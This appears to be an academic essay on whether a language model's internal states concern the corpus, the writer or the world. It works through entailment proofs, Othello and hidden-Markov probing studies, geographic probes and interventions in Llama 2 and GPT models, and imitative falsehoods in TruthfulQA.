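Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a sufficiently capable language model could connect its symbols to the outside world by forming hypotheses about the processes that produce its text. Bender and Koller's octopus can't see the islands, but if it were capable enough, it might guess what kind of creature was sending the messages. From an underwater Wikipedia, it could make guesses about the people who wrote the articles and the world they were describing. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses of this kind.

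The first part of such a hypothesis is about the writers, which suggests the source-directed reading. That reading competes with the world-directed reading, because a hypothesis about a misinformed writer can be correct even when the writer's beliefs are false. It also competes with the corpus-directed reading, because what the writer believes is a different fact from what the next token is.

A small calculation shows why a predictor would need information about the writer. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other 30 per cent think it is Sydney. All of them name the city they believe to be the capital 98 per cent of the time and the other city 2 per cent of the time. Without any other information, the best probability for "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" would be

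0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that the same writer has already called Lagos the capital of Nigeria. Perhaps 5 per cent of the writers who know about Canberra would make this mistake, and 60 per cent of those who don't. The probability that this writer knows about Canberra then falls to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16.

The best probability for "Canberra" falls with it, to about 0.18. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistake about Nigeria matters only as a sign of whether the writer knows about Canberra.) In texts that contain this mistake, a model that took account of it would have an average loss of 0.47, compared with 1.03 for a model that ignored it and kept the probability at 0.69.

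A sentence about Nigeria has changed the best prediction about Australia, although it doesn't affect what Australia's capital is. The sentences are connected because they have the same writer. A state that recorded that the writer is poorly informed about capitals would help predict both sentences, as well as later ones about Brazil or Turkey. The state would be correct if the writer was poorly informed, even if the writer happened to get Australia right.

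The source-directed reading also works well for a novelist writing an ignorant character, for typing errors, and for long contexts that occur only once. A fact about the writer stays the same over many sentences, so it can explain a series of successful predictions in one document.

Not every source is a person with beliefs. An automatic weather station produces text, and an encyclopedia article may have dozens of authors who disagree. In these cases, the state would have to be about an instrument or a history of edits. This complicates the source-directed reading but isn't an objection to it, since texts do have different kinds of source.

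A more serious problem is that training doesn't respond to writers any more than it responds to cities. If a machine had produced exactly the same corpus by chance, the losses would have been the same, though there would have been no writers to be well or poorly informed. Someone who rejects the world-directed reading because only the text affects training should reject the source-directed reading for the same reason. "This writer is poorly informed" could be replaced with "this is the kind of text in which mistakes about capitals occur together" without making the predictions any worse.

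When a writer is wrong about a city, the text follows the writer's belief rather than the facts. An argument that relies on what explains the text in each document will therefore support the view that the model's states are about the writer, while one that relies on what many documents have in common may support the view that they are about the city. A model could have both kinds of state, with one that tracks Canberra and another that tracks who is writing about it.

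A state about a writer's belief may not be about the world, even though the belief that Canberra is the capital is about Canberra. We can keep track of people's beliefs without knowing what the beliefs are about. A visitor to an island may notice that the islanders avoid any place they call "tavu", and learn to predict where they will walk, without knowing whether the word means "holy", "haunted" or "full of snakes". The visitor knows which places each islander thinks are tavu, but can't tell whether any of them is right. A pretrained model could be in the same position with Canberra.

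It is difficult to test whether a model tracks what a human writer knew or intended, because there is rarely an independent record of either. Researchers can get a comparable record by generating the text with a program and logging the program's hidden state at every step.

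## Proofs and experiments with text from a known source

We fully know the source of a text when a program writes it, or when a proof stipulates how writers choose their sentences. We can then ask how much of the source a model has to encode to predict the text accurately.

### What an ideal model's probabilities reveal

A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that you can work out which sentences entail which from the probabilities of an ideal model, which gives every text exactly the probability with which speakers produce it. The proof also needs assumptions about how speakers choose what to say. The paper is a reply to Bender and Koller's claim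 that a model can't learn meaning from text alone.

The simplest version assumes that they choose at random from the sentences they believe. Suppose that a language contains only the two sentences about John, and that every text is two sentences long. Half of the speakers believe that John has two cats, so they accept both sentences. The other half believe that he has exactly one, so they can only say "John has a cat" twice. The texts then have these probabilities:

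| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "John has two cats. John has two cats." | 1/8 |
| "John has two cats. John has a cat." | 1/8 |
| "John has a cat. John has two cats." | 1/8 |
| "John has a cat. John has a cat." | 5/8 |

After saying "John has two cats", a speaker is as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat the sentence, because anyone who believes that John has two cats also believes that he has one. After saying "John has a cat", a speaker is five times as likely to repeat it as to say "John has two cats", because some speakers don't believe that he has two. In general, sentence x entails sentence y if and only if x followed by y is exactly as probable as x followed by x.

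Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. The probability that such a speaker produces a text rises with the information it gives a listener and falls with the cost of producing it. The listener absorbs each sentence completely, so a sentence that follows from earlier ones adds nothing. For these speakers, x entails y if and only if

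p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop).

Both sides compare saying y with stopping. On the right, y repeats what was just said, so it adds no information. If x entails y, then y adds no information on the left either, so only its cost matters and the two ratios are equal.

The theorem depends on what speakers believe but not on whether they are right. Each "world" in the proof is a speaker's state of belief, so the result would be the same if John had no cats. Entailments also don't determine what sentences are about. If we reinterpreted "John" as a name for Tom and "cat" as a word for dogs, every entailment would stay the same. Merrill and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, since they claim only that an ideal model encodes meaning in the sense of relations between sentences.

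Real models also aren't ideal. The test uses the probability that a speaker says y twice, which people rarely do. A model's probabilities for such rare texts can be badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss, so training does little to correct the error. Counting sentences in a corpus instead is impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that the test would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. They detected entailment better than chance in an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances. They later published a correction, because pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other can also pass the test.

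In 2024, Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They scored each pair of sentences by the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. According to the theory, the score should be lower when x entails y, but it was higher on four broad collections of sentence pairs. The reversed test did better than chance and generally worked better with models that predicted text more accurately. But the original direction worked better for sentences that differed in their use of "and" or "or".

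The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six kinds of writing, from Wikipedia to restaurant reviews, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them. By a rough estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most once in 20,000. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions, such as a customer insisting that the fruit in a beer was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. Merrill, Wu and colleagues suggest that people often state both an explanation and its conclusion because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. They acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the result.

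The models' probabilities therefore depend on how sentences are related in meaning, as the 2022 paper predicted. But the models seem to have learned this relation as it appears in the way people write, including their redundancy. We would expect this if success means predicting what writers write.

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) offer an opposing proof. They argue that language models can't learn what "every" means, and so can't learn entailment, which logicians define in terms of every possible situation. Their example is "Every object is blue". A model has to judge whether a list of the form "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue" fits this sentence, however long the list is. To count as having learned the meaning, it must give every list that fits a probability above some fixed threshold. But the probability of a text is the product of the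 probabilities of its parts, so a long enough list will fall below any threshold.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which starts with a model that already has the right probabilities. The threshold is also demanding. The entailment test compares the probabilities of different texts, and a comparison can be informative even when all the probabilities are tiny. Another version of the proof doesn't need the threshold but assumes that the model initially treats all continuations as equally likely. No learner could generalise from that starting point, since the blue objects it had seen would be no guide to the next one.

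### An Othello board inside a model

These proofs concern a model's output. To find out what its internal states track, researchers have trained models on records of board games, where they can work out the position after every move.

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that a line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The opponent's discs in that line then change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but the written record lists only the squares where players put new discs.

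Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such records, which a program produced by choosing legal moves at random. The model's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that start with discs on them. The researchers gave the model no information about the rules or the layout of the board. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

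They then used probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. Their best probe classified each square as empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26 per cent on a network with random weights.

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the board with that change. Across 1,000 cases, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, it averaged 2.68 errors when measured against the same altered boards. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal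 game could reach.

Linear probes, the simplest kind, had failed on more than 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had been trained to detect the wrong categories. When the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. They could then change a disc's owner in the model's activity just by adding a vector.

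These categories suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players and depends on whose discs are where. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, state a similar principle in general terms, that a model learns a distinction only if doing so helps it predict the next token. They compare this with the pragmatist John Dewey's view that we test an idea by the consequences of the acts it leads to, with predictions in place of acts.

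Later work has extended the result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, read the board from a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba, in *From States to Dynamics*, looked at the rules rather than the board. Their linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished between moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs and moves by the wrong player. The total probability the model gave to illegal moves rose during the game but stayed at around 7 per cent or less. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the activity their probes read affects the model's predictions.

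Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of OthelloGPT than the complete board. This differs from the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so the model could predict them without first computing the complete board. The model still used its board representation late in the game, since interventions on it changed the predictions.

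Suppose a state in the model marks square E6 as "mine". It contributes to predictions about many different moves, and those predictions are accurate if the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. If we replace usefulness with accuracy in Ramsey's formula, the state's truth condition is that the disc belongs to that player. This content is richer than "the next token is C4", and the interventions are good evidence for it.

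But as in chess, the listed moves determine the board, and Li and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves. There was also no physical board, since a program had generated the games. Finding a representation of the board inside the model therefore doesn't show whether the model's states are about text or about something beyond it.

To separate the two, we would need games whose records left out something that happened on the board. For example, a player's sleeve might sometimes turn over a disc, and both players might carry on without noticing. Some of the recorded moves would then look illegal. A good predictor would have to allow for the possibility of a turned disc, and the position would be a hidden cause of the text.

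### Estimating a hidden state

A hidden Markov process produces text from a hidden cause of this kind. At each step, it is in one of several hidden states. It emits a token and then moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. We can call its hidden states "zero", "one" and "random", after what it is about to emit. An observer who joins at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer then sees a 1. The process can't have been in "zero", and the probability that it was in "one" is

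(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The process has since moved to its next state, which is "random" with probability 2/3 and "zero" with probability 1/3. Shai and colleagues call a set of probabilities like this a belief state: the best estimate of the hidden state given the tokens so far.

Different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next token:

| Digits seen | Belief state | Probability that the next digit is 1 | If the next digit is 0, the one after it is |
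|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly "random" | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | "Zero" or "one", equally likely | 1/2 | 1 |

A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well but would often get the one after it wrong. Distinguishing such cases is therefore useful even though training scores only the next token. For a recurrent network, which carries all its information about the past forward in one state, optimal prediction mathematically requires this distinction. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can access earlier tokens at every step, so Shai and colleagues had to test experimentally whether transformers also keep track of belief states.

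Researchers trained small four-layer transformers on text from two hidden Markov processes. One process had three hidden states, and its possible belief states formed a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's final layer reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each went with the wrong input, the pattern disappeared.

The other process emitted two random digits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's internal representations with the distances between the true belief states and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they used the distances between next-token predictions instead of belief states, the R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions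 that did not affect the prediction of the next token.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from small networks to six openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave the models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them designed for the study. After thousands of letters, the models predicted the sequences well, and linear probes could recover the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more than the next-token probabilities alone could explain. Replacing the part of the models' activity that encoded the belief state shifted their predictions towards those that fitted the new state.

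No earlier training had rewarded these models for tracking these particular processes. If the states have a function because of their selection history, it must be a more general one, such as working out what kind of source is producing the current text. Shai and colleagues expect that a model predicting human writing would similarly have to work out both what kind of person is writing and what state that person is currently in, but they haven't tested this.

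These experiments support the source-directed reading more than Othello does, because the text doesn't always determine the hidden state. After a single 1, the process may be in "random" or in "zero", and the program's log shows which, though the text doesn't. A model state that favours "random" can therefore be the best estimate from the text and still favour the wrong hidden state. Shai and colleagues note that in games such as Othello, where the moves determine the position, belief states correspond to boards, so the best estimate can't differ from the actual position.

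A supporter of the corpus-directed reading can still describe the results without mentioning a source. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same text with the same probabilities. For example, the program that emits 0, 1 and a random digit could have six hidden states instead of three, and alternate between two identical sets. Tracking which set was in use would not help a network predict the program's output. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the network needs the probability of every possible future sequence of tokens. On this description, its states are still about text, but about all the text to come rather than just the next token.

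The interventions don't settle what the states are about either. A belief state includes the information needed to predict the next token, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this information alone could explain the change in the models' output. They haven't established whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. If it does, that would be better evidence against the view that the states are about only the next token, but the states could still be about either the hidden source or the future text.

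### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

In all these experiments, researchers looked for a particular structure and found it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked how well a model could predict without having the right structure. They considered sources with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. On a street map, for example, the states are intersections and the tokens are directions such as "north" and "east".

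They proved that a model recovers such a source, meaning that it allows the same sequences as the source, if and only if it allows every valid next token and no invalid one. Two cities with the same layout would allow the same sequences, so even a perfect model wouldn't show which city its states were about.

Predictions that are almost exactly right guarantee much less. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A move is valid unless its column is full. Now take a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If every combination of column heights from 0 to 1,000 counts once, the share of positions with no full column is

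(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

All of the model's predictions are valid in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board. Two positions may differ only in what becomes possible many moves later, so testing only the next move won't show whether a model distinguishes them.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different sets of continuations after two that lead to different states. They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turns were valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Probes also seemed to recover the taxi's current location.

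The longer tests gave very different results. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Othello models can fail in the same way. Cao and colleagues summarise findings by Vafa's group on a model trained on human championship games. The model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. A model trained on random games treated identical boards much more consistently.

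There are two possible reasons for the difference. The championship collection had only about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the model may not have had enough data. Predicting the two collections also requires different knowledge. Any legal move can appear in a random game, so a model has to know exactly which moves are legal. Experts avoid many legal moves, so a model can predict their games accurately while giving those moves almost no probability, even though that would misrepresent the rules. Similarly, a taxi model trained on shortest routes may ignore real streets that those routes don't use. This could explain why some streets are missing from its map, but not why the map includes streets that don't exist.

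The taxi model's states could be about Manhattan's streets even if the map its predictions imply is incoherent, just as a tourist can have false beliefs about the city. But an incoherent map does undermine the argument from success. If the predictions are accurate although the map is wrong, their accuracy doesn't depend on the map being right, so Ramsey's formula can't make the map part of the states' truth conditions. Individual states could still track something narrower, such as the taxi's current location or which turns are possible there.

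*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. The researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the model had already organised its predictions around Newton's laws, these examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational forces did not appear in the model's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

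Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits well enough to predict where a planet would be, decades before Newton explained them. The orbit model may have learned something similar. If so, its states could be about positions and the shapes of orbits, because its predictions depend on getting those right. But its success gives no reason to think any of them are about gravity.

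## Interventions on models trained on human writing

Human writers, unlike programs, don't log their hidden states, but there are independent records of many things they write about. An atlas gives the positions of cities, for example, so researchers can compare a model's internal activity with those positions. If they find a match, they can change the matching activity to see whether the model's predictions depend on it.

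### A map in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a map in the pretrained versions of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the vector of each name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors. On new places, the probes for the largest model had an R² of 0.91. The R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. Similar probes for the year historical figures died had an R² of 0.84.

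Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics, but they also pointed out a weakness. A model might have a marker for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe is trained on real coordinates, so it could learn to place everything with the "France" marker in the middle of France. The map would then look good even though its geography came from the probe rather than the model.

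To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect map to 0.5 for random guessing. For the largest model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.16, so the probes did worse on countries left out of their training but still much better than chance. The probes tended to put a country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has a map.

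### How word statistics produce maps

Even if the map is in the model, it may be a by-product of how people use words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. One of its examples is that language models arrange the vectors for the 12 months in a circle. In English Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each month is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

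A circle is a natural way to store such a pattern. Suppose that a model gives month number m the vector

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°).

We can measure how similar two vectors are by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. For months m and n, this gives cos(30(m − n)°), which depends only on how far apart the months are. The similarity is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for months half a year apart.

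Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word vectors, computed from how often pairs of words occur together, form this kind of shape when the statistics have this kind of pattern. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear probe can read dates or coordinates off such vectors. The circle remained even when they deleted the counts for pairs of months, because many other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August".

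This result explains the circle by word statistics, so a supporter of the corpus-directed reading can say that the model needs nothing else. But it also traces those statistics to a single hidden variable, the time of year, which a supporter of the world-directed reading can say the model has learned.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, which are the same in every context, to find out how much of Llama 2's map they could reproduce. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. A second kind of static vector represented a whole Wikipedia article, so places with the same name had separate vectors. The table gives results for places that had both kinds of vector.

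| Vectors | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Static, one per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2, smallest model | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of the clues to a place's longitude in the static vectors come from words that aren't about geography. The vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for places further west were closer to those for the names of American universities. Together these words narrow down the longitude, though no single one is enough to determine it.

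High scores also don't require detailed geographic information. Predicting every place's position as the average for places in its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. When Barenholtz left a continent out of a probe's training, the predictions for that continent were worse than always guessing the average position, for both Llama 2 and the static vectors.

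Llama 2's typical error is still less than a third of that of the best static vectors, and Llama 2 is better at ordering places within a country. Barenholtz concludes that we can't tell from a successful probe whether a model represents places or only which words appear near their names. Given Llama 2's advantage, Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack maps.

### Pushing cities off the map

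A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-Neo, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights, does so. They gave it the name of a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". At the model's 12th layer, they changed the vector of the place name's last token in 80 small steps. Every step moved the probe's output closer to the city's true coordinates in one version of the test and further away in the other. The model then continued its computation from the altered vector.

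Moving towards the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving away from them reduced it almost to zero. The model's score for the correct country, before conversion into a probability, rose by an average of 0.01 in the first case and fell by 9.25 in the second. If the other scores stayed the same, a fall of 9.25 would divide the odds of the right answer by about 10,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help much. They conclude that it uses an internal model of space.

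But the two versions may have differed greatly in size. Suppose each step changes the error of a linear probe, fitted by squared error, by 5 per cent (an invented figure). Eighty steps towards the true coordinates multiply the error by 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.02, and it can never fall below zero. Eighty steps away multiply it by 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50. After the steps away, the altered vector could be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, which alone might make the answers worse. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found similar damage in another experiment, where pushing a model's activity in a straight line tended to produce predictions that didn't fit the intended pattern.

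A random change of the same size would be a good control. Chen and colleagues tried random changes in an earlier experiment, and these made no difference, while moving away from the true coordinates again reduced accuracy. In that experiment, they also pushed the vector for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. These shifts are better evidence than the collapse in accuracy because general damage wouldn't favour South America. But the scores came from a separate classifier that the researchers trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own predictions of the next word.

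Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a smaller scale but measured the effect on real text. They set single neurons, the network's basic units, to zero while the smallest Llama 2 model processed Wikipedia articles. One article called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. With one neuron off, the loss on the word "Europe" in that sentence rose by 1.97, which means its probability fell to about a seventh of its earlier value. This shows that the neuron helped the model predict text, which is the kind of success that matters for a pretrained model. However, Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten passages where the loss rose most, and the next word was "Europe" in half of them, so the neuron might help with places in Europe or just with the word.

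*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* faces a similar ambiguity.

In this 2025 paper, researchers added a vector for a direction, such as "right", to a model's activity and asked the model where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3 per cent of cases. But they added the vector at the last token, just before the model answered, so it may only have made the word for that direction more likely.

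### Turning countries into capitals

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied how models recall capitals. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, an example question and answer about one country's capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the vector at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. The top prediction was "Poland" for several layers and switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19.

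The switch came from the layer's feed-forward network, a component that works on one token's vector at a time and adds another vector to it. Merullo and colleagues substituted this added vector for the feed-forward networks' output in the last six layers while the model processed a nonsense phrase, such as "table mug free China", repeated several times. The text contained no request for a capital, but the vector from the question about Poland made "Beijing" the top prediction.

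The vector didn't always work so well. Across the world's countries and territories, it raised the capital's average rank among possible next tokens from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for US states. Sometimes it promoted the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Its effect on capitals was also weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

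Merullo and colleagues think many of the failures involved countries that the training text seldom mentioned, so the model had only a weak link between country and capital. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found a related pattern in 78 country-capital pairs. As researchers compressed or disturbed several models, the models tended to retain a capital longer if it appeared more often with its country in text, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.55. This doesn't favour the corpus-directed reading, though, because people also better remember facts they have come across often.

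The successes show, as a probe can't, that the model's output depended on a relation between vectors. One vector worked for many countries, so the model wasn't just looking up each pair separately. But the relation could be between countries and their capitals or between the words for them. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had already found that simple word vectors support the same arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome".

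The experiment also doesn't show that the vector improved the model's predictions. After "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", the most likely next word is "China", so "Beijing" is a worse prediction of the text. Another of Merullo and colleagues' experiments provides better evidence on this point. When they removed feed-forward networks from the later layers, accuracy fell much faster if a model had to recall the answer than if the prompt already contained it.

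*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* moved the arithmetic into ordinary sentences.

The 2023 paper reports that, with a country–capital vector added, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Belarus with "Minsk" and one about Mongolia with "Ulaanbaatar". Each city is its country's capital and largest city, so the examples don't show whether the vector stands for being the capital or for being the city people usually mention. Australia would be a better test because its capital, Canberra, is not its largest city.

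### Williams's comparative test

The test that Williams proposes, which compares real geography with word statistics, would go roughly like this for capitals:

1. Choose a layer where the relation between the vectors for countries and cities affects the model's output.
2. Draw up two target layouts for the layer. One pairs each country with its actual capital, and the other pairs it with the city it appears with most often in text.
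3. Move the model's activity a little towards the first layout and, in a separate run, equally far towards the second.
4. Measure how well the model predicts text in a wide range of relevant contexts after each change.

Besides testing which change helps more, researchers could weaken each match. Weakening the one the model relies on should do more harm. Moving activity away from both layouts by the same amount would help control for the general damage that may have affected Chen and colleagues' results.

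Williams criticizes Chen and colleagues for changing only the match with real geography, which left them nothing to compare it with. Williams also objects that they counted an answer as a success if it named the right country, although GPT-Neo had been trained only to predict text. Williams argues that correctness is the right measure only for models whose later training rewarded correct answers.

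The choice of measure can reverse a result. Suppose 70 per cent of texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney". A model gives these cities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an intervention changes them to 0.99 and 0.01.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Canberra | Canberra |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Average loss on the text | 0.63 | 1.39 |

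By the standard of geography, the intervention has improved the model. As a predictor of this text, the model is now much worse.

The choice of measure probably matters less for Chen and colleagues' own results. Most people write "Japan" when they say which country Tokyo is in, so an intervention that makes "Japan" very unlikely also makes the model worse at predicting text. The lack of a comparison is the more serious problem, because an intervention that disrupts the match with the map would also disrupt the match with any word statistics that mirror the map.

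No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run Williams's test. Several studies have parts of it:

| Study | Changes the model's activity | Measures success by the text | Compares geography with word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark (single neurons) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Merullo and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Barenholtz | No | No | Yes |

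Barenholtz's method could be adapted for the missing experiment. Barenholtz calculated which part of Llama 2's activity the static word vectors could predict, subtracted it and trained a new probe on the rest. This removed no more than a third of the variation in the activity, but the R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting a random part of the same size made almost no difference. The subtractions changed only the probe's input, but researchers could put the reduced activity back into the model, let it continue and measure how much the loss on real text rose. They could then repeat the test, this time subtracting the part of the activity that matches real coordinates but not the word vectors.

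The model's activity does seem to contain some information related to location that static vectors lack. After Barenholtz removed all information about a place's country and anything else the static vectors could predict, a probe could still partly order the places within a country from south to north, with a correlation of 0.46. The remaining signal may reflect real geography, or word associations too subtle for static vectors to capture. Nobody has tested whether it helps the model predict text.

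The result of Williams's test would also depend on which word statistics researchers chose. Counting how often a country and a city appear together might favour Sydney, but word vectors combine information from many other words. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, applying the relation between France and Paris to Florida gives the state capital, Tallahassee, rather than the much better-known Miami. Even if geography beat simple counts, the model might still be relying on the statistics that word vectors capture. A fairer rival to geography would be a layout based on word vectors from the model's own training corpus, although the better these vectors pick out capitals, the less often the two layouts will differ.

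The source-directed reading would need a third layout, based on what writers believe. It might pair Australia with Canberra in a text by a well-informed writer and with Sydney in a text by a writer who thinks Sydney is the capital. Researchers would then have to know what each text's writer believed and adjust the model's activity separately for each text.

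## Cases where likely text and the facts disagree

Popular misconceptions can help distinguish the three readings. Many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and some of them believe it, but it isn't true.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on such cases with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. One is that the model hasn't learned its training text well enough, as when GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. The other is that the false answer is likely in the training text, which makes it an "imitative falsehood". Repeating the superstition about mirrors may be an example. Unlike the wrong product, such an answer may not be a mistake as a prediction of text.

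Larger models predict text better, so if the states behind their answers are about the text, larger models should repeat popular falsehoods more often. If the states are about the world, larger models should repeat them less often, provided they have learned more facts. If the states are about the writer, the answers should depend on signs of who is writing, so a prompt that suggests a careful writer should produce fewer falsehoods.

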